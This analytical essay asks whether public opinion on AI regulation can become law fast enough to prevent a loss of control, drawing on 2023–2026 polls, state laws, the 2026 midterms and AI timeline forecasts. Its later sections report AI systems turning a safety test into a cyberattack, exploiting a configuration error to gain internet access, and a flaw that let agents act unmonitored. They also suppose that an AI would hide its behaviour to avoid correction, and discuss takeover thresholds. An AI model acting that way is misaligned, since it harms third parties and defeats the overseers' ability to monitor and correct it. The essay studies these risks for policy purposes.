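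Some of the mismatch between policy and majority opinion is delay. Caughey and Warshaw found that the match improves over the decades after an issue reaches the agenda. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms that states often depart from majority opinion, but reports some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was larger, even after the researchers controlled for the state's earlier policy. A narrow majority may therefore have to grow before policy changes to match it.

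### What makes an issue fast or slow

This evidence suggests that policy follows opinion fastest when demand is clear and lopsided, the issue is salient, one body can make the decision, and no organized group has much to lose. The third condition has the weakest support. Soroka and Wlezien expected national governments to respond less to opinion on matters that local or provincial governments handle. But *Dynamic Agenda Representation in Comparative Perspective* (Bevan and Jennings, 2013) compared six countries and found that national governments in the more federal ones responded more to the public's priorities.

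Whether the bodies that share responsibility can block one another may matter more than how many there are. Each additional body makes change less likely if all must agree, but more likely if each can act alone. Medicaid expansion shows both effects. The federal arrangement let most states expand the program while others refused, but in Wisconsin, 82 percent support did not persuade a legislature with safe seats.

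Wisconsin also shows that strength on one condition may not make up for weakness on another. A simple model of this multiplies the conditions together. Suppose a government would close half of the gap each year if it gave an issue its full attention and met no obstacles. If salience is 0.8 and a proposal has an 80 percent chance of getting past its opponents, the government closes an average of 32 percent of the gap a year (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), which gives a half-life of 1.8 years. If both figures are 0.2, it closes 2 percent a year, and the half-life is 34 years.

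The table follows ten invented issues, five of each kind, that all start with the same gap. The last column shows the half-life a researcher would calculate by pooling all ten.

| Years since the gap opened | Gap left on fast issues | Gap left on slow issues | Average gap left | Half-life calculated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 98% | 83% | 3.7 years |
| 5 | 15% | 90% | 52% | 5.4 years |
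| 10 | 2% | 82% | 42% | 8.0 years |
| 20 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 12.6 years |

With ten years of data, the researcher would report a half-life of eight years. The true half-life is less than a quarter of that for the fast issues and more than four times that for the slow ones. A longer study would give a longer estimate, because after a few years nearly all the remaining gap is on the slow issues. Two careful studies of the same government could therefore report quite different lags only because one covers more years.

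An issue can also change from one kind to the other. A disaster may make an obscure problem salient overnight, or an election may remove the person who was blocking a bill, and a gap that had barely shrunk in twenty years may close within a year. The timing is seldom predictable, and the resulting law is likely to reflect what officials understood in the few months when they were paying attention. If the law is badly designed, anyone who wants to fix it has to get past the same veto points, usually after the public has moved on.

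## Public opinion and law on AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who study defence or welfare spending have decades of polls and budgets to draw on, but those who study AI policy have only about three years of evidence. American pollsters seldom asked about AI policy before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have asked often since then, but usually with different wording each time. The American state laws on the most powerful AI models date only from 2025 and 2026.

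### Slower, faster or the same

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the press release that introduced this American think tank in August 2023, reported an early clear majority for slowing AI. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. Asked to choose, 72 percent preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8 percent speeding it up. Sixty-two percent were mainly concerned about AI and 21 percent mainly excited. Support for a new federal agency to regulate AI was weaker, with 56 percent in favor, 14 percent opposed and 30 percent unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

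The institute had an interest in such answers. It described its mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and it said the field needed an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion". YouGov is an established polling company, so the sample is probably sound. But the question about pace had no middle option, so people who were happy with the current pace had to pick a side or say they were unsure.

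Other pollsters asked about pace in 2023 and got quite different numbers. The research group AI Impacts collected several of these polls, including one by the polling company Public First (not the political group of the same name that spent money on the 2026 elections). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* adds figures from the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI.

| Pollster | Choices | Slower | Faster | Neither or unsure |
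|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Slow down, or speed up | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Data for Progress | Agree with an argument for slowing, or one against | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Sentience Institute | Too fast, fine, or too slow | 49% | 2.5% | 49% |
| Public First | Slow down, keep the same pace, or accelerate | 33% | 11% | 56% |

In all four polls, more people wanted AI to go slower than wanted it to go faster, but those who wanted it slower were a majority only where the pollster offered no middle option. This matters because the public's preferred level is that of the median person. In the Public First poll, where 39 percent chose "the same", the median person among those with an opinion was content with the current pace. In the Sentience Institute's survey, the median person wanted it slower.

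Adding reasons to the answer choices also changes the answers, though less than one might expect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. The option to advance rapidly came with a reason, staying ahead of countries like China, but 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that majorities in a February 2026 survey think AI is advancing too quickly.

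### Too little regulation

None of these answers measures relative preference in the model's sense, because the pace of AI is not a government policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has measured it by asking whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, the wording pollsters have long used in questions about budgets.

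*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, May 2026) reports a survey by SSRS of a representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between 17 February and 20 March. When asked about government regulation of AI, 65 percent said there was "too little", 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". Net support for more regulation was therefore +57, as high as the long-run average for US health spending, and in both cases some people may ask for more simply because it sounds good. Even among those who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

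The center repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 percent answered "too little", 22 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". The change in "too little" could easily be due to chance.

Few other questions allow a comparison over time, but two pollsters have repeated theirs in the same words. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a March 2026 poll, in which live interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults, with one from April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes from a project with Bentley University that began tracking opinion in 2023.

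| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
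| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

In Gallup's longer series, American attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then fell back roughly to where they had started, though the polls since 2025 alone would suggest a steady turn against AI. The AI Policy Institute's polls also show no rise in concern. In June 2026, 56 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited and 18 percent were more excited, compared with 62 and 21 percent in 2023, although the two polls used different panels and the later one covered only likely voters.

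Demand for regulation may not follow people's view of the technology. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, lists a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of AI, 15 points more than in a similar poll a year earlier. Around the same time, Gallup's respondents were becoming less negative about AI. The two polls on regulation may have worded the question differently, so the comparison is rough.

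Quinnipiac's question cannot measure net support for regulation, because it asks whether the government is doing enough, and someone who thinks there is too much regulation has no obvious answer except "yes". The five-point rise between its two polls is also only slightly larger than sampling error could produce with samples of that size.

### What kind of regulation

A majority for "more regulation" is weak evidence of which rules people would accept. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out. On 10 and 11 June the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Weighting such a panel to match the population is a weaker safeguard than drawing a random sample, as Annenberg and Quinnipiac do. The institute also wrote the questions itself this time, but it published the full wording and presented each policy with the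 strongest objection to it.

Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. They also chose a ban over no regulation, by 63 to 17 percent. The ban did much better against the unpopular alternative, so winning a single forced choice doesn't necessarily show support for an option. Similarly, support for a local ban on data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules and 38 percent when the alternative came with rules, although the institute described the ban identically both times.

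Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. The report's highest figures come from questions that ask whether people agree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement. Of those asked, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84 percent agreed that loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address. The institute did not say how an off switch would work or what it would cost. These results suggest that almost nobody opposes the idea, but they do not show how many voters would give something up for it.

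The institute reports almost no difference between the parties, with 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans supporting mandatory standards. In the Annenberg survey, however, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. Both results may be right, because Annenberg asked people to judge a government led by a Republican president, and a Republican who wants strict standards may trust President Trump to be handling the matter. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found the same effect in confidence that the government can regulate AI well. If trust in the president explains the gap, some of the demand for regulation is a reaction to who is president, as Coggins and colleagues would predict, and it could shrink when the presidency changes party, even without any new rule.

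Voters also disagree on who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Annenberg offered only two choices and found 52 percent for the federal government, 15 percent for the states and 33 percent unsure. But the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI.

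### Did AI change votes in November 2026?

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues. The economy came first, at 84 percent. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. AI and data centres came tenth of eleven, ahead only of climate change, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, also cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

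Exit polls give much higher figures. NBC found that 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The gap between less than 1 percent and more than 50 percent comes largely from the question. Voters who rate each issue separately can call all of them major, and about nine in ten called government corruption major (CBS News, 2026). Voters who must name one issue rarely name AI, but Wlezien objected that answers to this kind of question do not show how much people care about an issue.

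Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Several winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats.

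It is hard to know how many of these people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI. President Trump's approval rating was 38 percent, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Gallup also found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, so a Democratic lead among voters who call AI important does not show that AI changed their votes. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre as well, and most of them still voted Republican.

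Campaign spending over AI policy is weaker evidence of public opinion than its size suggests. Public First, a political group whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology executives fund, spent at least $54 million for lighter federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Both groups' television and digital ads also largely avoided AI (Curi, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, 2026), so voters who responded to them were mostly responding to something else.

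Two sponsors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

Voters gave their clearest answer in local ballot measures to restrict data centres, most of which passed, 21 of them in Ohio. The measures ranged from zoning requirements to outright bans and concerned electricity, water and land. Towns can block construction this way, but they cannot set safety standards for models that companies train elsewhere.

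### The laws and their dates

The table lists the main rules and counts calendar months from July 2023, when the AI Policy Institute found that a majority favored slowing AI. "Earliest enforcement" is when an authority could first act, and a penalty would take longer.

| Rule | Proposed | Signed | Main duties begin | Earliest enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 (27 months before) | June 2024 (11) | February 2025 (19) for banned uses, August 2025 (25) for general-purpose models | August 2025 (25) for banned uses, August 2026 (37) for general-purpose models |
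| California SB 53 | January 2025 (18) | September 2025 (26) | January 2026 (30) | January 2026 (30) |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 (20) | December 2025 (29) | January 2027 (42) | January 2027 (42) |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | July 2026 (36) | Audits from 2028 (54 or more) | 2028 (54 or more) for the audits |
| White House accord | None | September 2026 (38) | None in law | None |

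The European dates show how long legislation can take, but they do not measure a response to these polls, since Americans do not vote in European elections and the European Commission proposed its law before the polls existed. The EU needed 38 months from proposal to signature and another 26 before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

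In the three American states, between 26 and 36 months passed from the July 2023 poll to a governor's signature. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, the same month YouGov found that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation. The veto delayed legislation by exactly a year, until Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

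The federal executive responded fastest. In October 2023, three months after the poll, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, though his staff had been working on the order before the poll came out. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

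By the 2026 elections Congress had not passed a general framework for AI. The nearest thing to one was the accord that Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

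The intervals depend on a starting date set partly by when pollsters happened to ask. A majority may have wanted AI to slow down before anyone asked, in which case the true lags are longer. A stricter count might start from April 2025, when Quinnipiac first asked about regulation in wording it later repeated. By that count, California's signature came 5 months after the poll found a majority, New York's 8 months after and Illinois's 15. But Wiener had introduced SB 53 before that poll.

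Dates alone do not show that public opinion caused any of these laws. The release of ChatGPT may have influenced legislators and voters separately. Some legislators had their own reasons to act, and groups such as the AI Policy Institute were trying to influence both the public and lawmakers. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation, but all three state laws in the table come from states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, so party control evidently mattered, whatever effect opinion had.

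The intervals are also not enough to calculate a half-life, because they do not show how much of the gap each law closed. A duty to publish a safety plan falls short of the mandatory standards that 78 percent of voters preferred to no regulation, but there is no common unit for measuring by how much.

### Is opinion on AI thermostatic?

If the model applies to AI, demand for regulation should have fallen once governments passed rules, but so far no drop is visible. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, California and New York signed their laws, and the share of respondents saying the government was not doing enough rose from 69 to 74 percent.

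This is weak evidence against the model, because national polls could hardly detect such a reaction. California and New York have about 17 percent of the US population. If their laws cut demand for more regulation among their own residents by 10 points and had no effect elsewhere, the national figure would fall by only 1.7 points, well within the margin of error of every poll here. A sample of 1,330 adults includes about 155 Californians, and with Annenberg's weighting the margin of error for them alone would be roughly 10 points.

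The level of regulation people prefer has probably changed as well. Between the same two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. If people now want stricter rules than they did in 2025, demand for more regulation can rise even while policy tightens. Separating the effect of changing preferences from that of changing policy would require a proxy for the preferred level, as in the research on spending. Nobody has established one for AI, and the Annenberg series has two data points, four months apart.

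A better test would ask the "too little, too much" question of large samples in a state with a new law and in a similar state without one, before and after the law takes effect. Researchers could do this with New York's RAISE Act around January 2027. They would also have to ask whether people had heard of the law, because regulation is harder to follow in the news than spending.

Public opinion on data centres comes closest to a thermostatic pattern. In the Annenberg surveys, net support for building them locally fell from −28 to −46 in four months. Residents can see a new data centre and connect it to their electricity bills, so people who want only a few would increasingly oppose new ones as companies build more. But Annenberg did not measure construction, and the fall may equally reflect a change in opinion about AI in general. Pew found that 61 percent of voters dislike politicians who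 support data centres nearby, and 8 percent like them.

### Where AI is likely to move quickly or slowly

Public opinion strongly favours regulating AI, which should encourage a fast response, but few voters rank the issue near the top of their concerns, and well-funded opponents have much to lose from strict rules. Whether one body can decide alone depends on the level of government. A town council can refuse a data centre within months. A state controlled by one party took two to three years to enact a law, and weakened it along the way. Federal laws normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

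By Gilens and Page's figures, a proposal with 80 percent support has less than an even chance of becoming national policy within four years. Counting from the July 2023 poll, that period ends in July 2027. The salience of AI could still rise. In June 2026, 74 percent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute said AI would become a more important political issue.

Democrats in the new Congress have promised to act. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants the new House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey, who expects many subpoenas. A committee majority is enough to hold hearings, but binding standards need a president's signature or two thirds of both chambers, and the Cato Institute expects the White House to keep favouring self-regulation. If Trump vetoes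 such a bill and Congress cannot override him, a federal law could come no earlier than January 2029, five and a half years after the poll.

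## Would voters act in time to prevent a loss of control?

Some forecasters think AI could become very hard to control before 2029, while others think the danger is decades away. The pessimistic argument about voters has four premises.

1. Voters can prevent a loss of control only through policy that an authority enforces before the point of no return, after which no later policy could restore human control.
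2. Public opinion takes L years to become enforced policy.
3. The time from a clear warning to the point of no return is W years.
4. L is greater than W.

If all four hold, voters who wait for a clear warning will act too late. But this argument counts both L and W from the warning. If opinion turned H years before the warning, policy arrives L − H years after it, which is in time if L − H is less than W. For example, with L at five years and W at two, policy arrives three years too late if the public changes its mind at the warning, but with a year to spare if the public changed its mind four years earlier.

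### Why correcting the error afterwards would fail

In the thermostatic model, people ask for more of a policy only after they notice a shortfall, so the process works only for errors that a government can undo. Similarly, *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, argues that safety checks after the event are useless when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

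The faster a problem grows, the less adequate a delayed response becomes. Suppose the danger people notice doubles every year, and the government always does exactly what the danger of two years earlier required. Its response would always be a quarter of what was needed. A researcher would find that policy followed opinion perfectly with a two-year lag, until it was too late to prevent a loss of control.

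That point is hard to identify, even in principle. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI takeover would probably involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early threshold might be the day a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. A late one might be the death of more than a billion people. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late threshold, so W has to end at an early one. But voters are least likely to notice the early thresholds.

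### How much AI could change during a delay

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80 percent success in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table shows how that figure would grow if it doubled every four months.

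| Delay before policy takes effect | Doublings | Growth in task length | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 25 hours |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | 198 hours, or about 5 working weeks |
| 4 years | 12 | 4,096 times | 12,700 hours, or about 6 working years |

This illustration is not a forecast. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so every figure in the last column is beyond what it can measure well. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the length doubled every seven months, four years would multiply it by about 116 instead of 4,096. Being able to do longer tasks also doesn't by itself make a model uncontrollable. The safer conclusion is that a law prompted by one generation of AI systems may first apply to a very different one.

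### Forecasts that differ by decades

Comparing L with W requires a date for the point of no return. No forecast gives one, so the nearest substitutes are forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next update, from August 2026, compared actual progress with the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That is the right assumption for W, which measures how long people have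 if nobody intervenes.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it happens after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

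The table counts from the November 2026 elections and shows whether policy that takes one, three or ten years would arrive before each date.

| Milestone | Forecast date | L = 1 (November 2027) | L = 3 (November 2029) | L = 10 (November 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project, 75 percent pace | Mid-2027 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project, 60 percent pace | Early 2028 | In time by a few months | Too late | Too late |
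| AGI, experts' one-in-four date | 2039 | In time | In time | In time |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | In time | In time | In time |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | In time | In time | In time |

The rows in the table describe different milestones. An automated coder would come well before AGI as the institute defines it, and neither is the point of no return. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that going from an automated coder to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take another year and a half at full speed. Adding that to the earliest date in the table gives the end of 2028, which is still too soon for a response with a three-year lag to arrive in time.

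Experts may be underestimating AI progress, which would explain part of the gap between the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on such tests. But programming tests are weak evidence of how soon AI could do every kind of office work.

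AI progress has been slower than in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the group's forecast dates move a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks their model is too confident. He gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

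So whether premise 4 holds is a matter of probability. By Halstead's figures, a three-year lag would probably be too long to get policy in place before an automated coder. By the expert panel's figures, even a ten-year lag would probably be short enough to act before AGI. The panel's chance of AGI this century is 80 percent, and a quarter of that falls before 2039, so the chance of AGI before 2039 is about one in five.

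The two groups also disagree about how dangerous such systems would be. The AI Futures Project's example assumes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, though the project stresses how uncertain this is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, even if AI progressed rapidly. People could lose control without mass deaths, so the two figures measure different things, but they suggest very different views of how likely a deadline is at all.

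### Companies that stopped without a law

Premise 1 rules out help from anyone but voters. In 2026, though, OpenAI twice paused training without a new law requiring it. In July, its models turned a safety test into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused some of its training the following month and moved resources to safety. Liu (2026) reported in Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that part of the training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*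 (2026) reported that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI acted within weeks, far faster than any legislature. But the pauses were short, and a voluntary pause delays the danger without speeding up legislation. If W is a year and a half and L is three years, companies would have to hold back for another year and a half to close the gap. Every company close to the danger would have to do so, including those that had no incident of their own.

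Outsiders also cannot easily check what a company has done. Liu reports that some commentators asked what evidence they would ever see that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and that others suspected a safety pause could be cover for a disappointing training run. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

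Competition also discourages restraint. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Liu notes that investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

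In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that the pace of AI should be decided through democratic processes, not by any single lab or company. A company can hold that view and still do little to bring about a democratic decision, but the view fits poorly with the argument that voluntary pauses are enough.

### Officials who need no new law

Premise 2 treats every response to public opinion as a new law, but some officials can act at once with powers they already have. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone that night (Fortune, 2026).

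Congress had passed no new law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to tell a company privately that an activity needs a licence. Commerce had often used this power for sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, records that Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. By August, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, the administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models.

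So once officials decide to act, L can be a matter of hours. It is much less clear that voters influenced the decision. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and ARI says the criteria for blocking later releases were unspecified. People cannot tell whether a policy goes too far or not far enough if they do not know what it is, so the public cannot respond thermostatically to secret orders.

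The June order also dealt with a different problem, since according to Anthropic the government was worried about people getting around the models' safeguards against misuse. The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, and a loss of control could begin inside a company, with a model that nobody outside it has used. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect governments to be slow to restrict releases because governments usually regulate how people use a product. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 percent chance by 2028. The June order did not count as such a restriction because both models were already out.

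American voters have only weak control over these powers. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that the Democratic majorities can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. But they cannot issue export orders. Incumbents often adapt to public opinion because they want to be re-elected. A second-term president cannot run again, so he has a weaker reason to adapt, which is to help his party's next candidate win.

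Officials can also use only the powers and staff they already have. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal researchers Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and thinks the US government could force companies to slow down now with little preparation, for instance by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers and none for training. But it concedes that an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

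The table compares four actions from 2023 to 2026.

| Action | How soon it began | How long it lasted | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Commerce order to Anthropic | The night Anthropic announced it | 18 days | The Commerce Department |
| President Biden's order on AI safety tests | 3 months after a poll found a majority for slowing AI | About 15 months | The next president |
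| California's SB 53 | 30 months after the same poll | In force since January 2026 | The legislature, a court or a federal law |

Four cases are weak evidence, and the delays are measured from different events. But in these cases, when one person or company could act quickly, one person or company could also quickly reverse the action.

### Whether the warning has already come

Most Americans already want caution on AI, so the head start H may be several years. If opinion had shifted toward caution by July 2023, when the first of these polls found a majority for slowing AI, it did so more than three years before the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit reports that two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

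But a majority that ranks AI near the bottom of its concerns puts little pressure on Congress. In the pessimistic argument, a clear warning would persuade people that AI needs restraint, which most already believe, and move the issue up their list of concerns, which has barely happened. The AI Futures Project says the largest error in its *AI 2027* scenario was about the public's attention to AI. The survey it used to track attention showed no increase, though the group's impression was that AI had become much more prominent.

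There have been many smaller warnings. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents since the Hugging Face attack. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways to deliberately pace AI development. These warnings came before the elections, but few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

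A disaster might do more to move voters. The median expert on the panel saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it happened, even odds that it would come by 2035. Together these imply a chance of about 31 percent by 2035. In the fastest forecasts an automated coder arrives in 2027 or 2028, so a disaster that might move voters could easily come after it. Some of the panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. Others doubted it, and no one has data on how voters respond to such an event.

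The most dangerous case may produce no warning. An AI system that wanted to avoid correction would have reason to hide its behaviour until people could no longer stop it. This is a hypothesis, but the flaw that reviewers found at OpenAI shows how agents could have escaped monitoring. If the first unmistakable sign comes after the point of no return, W is zero and voters would act too late, however short the lag.

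### Losing control slowly

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence step by step, without a single moment when control is lost. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and cooperate. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them, even if no AI system ever rebels.

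A slow loss of control can still be hard to correct, because in this account the danger also weakens the correction. A ten-year lag would be tolerable if the danger took forty years and the government stayed equally responsive throughout. But suppose that b, the share of the remaining policy gap that the government closes each year, starts at 0.2 and halves every year as governments come to depend less on their citizens. The government closes 20 percent of the gap in the first year, 10 percent of what is left in the second, 5 percent in the third and so on. About 65 percent of the gap never closes. With b steady at 0.2, less than 11 percent would remain after ten years.

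The halving is an invented figure, and nobody has measured whether AI is making governments less responsive. But the example shows that control can be lost gradually. W is then undefined, because there is no particular year when action stops working. Voters would be better off acting early, while the government still responds strongly.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

The more evidence people demand before acting, the less time they have to use it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are plain, people and businesses depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore wanted decision makers to prefer choices that would be cheap to reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

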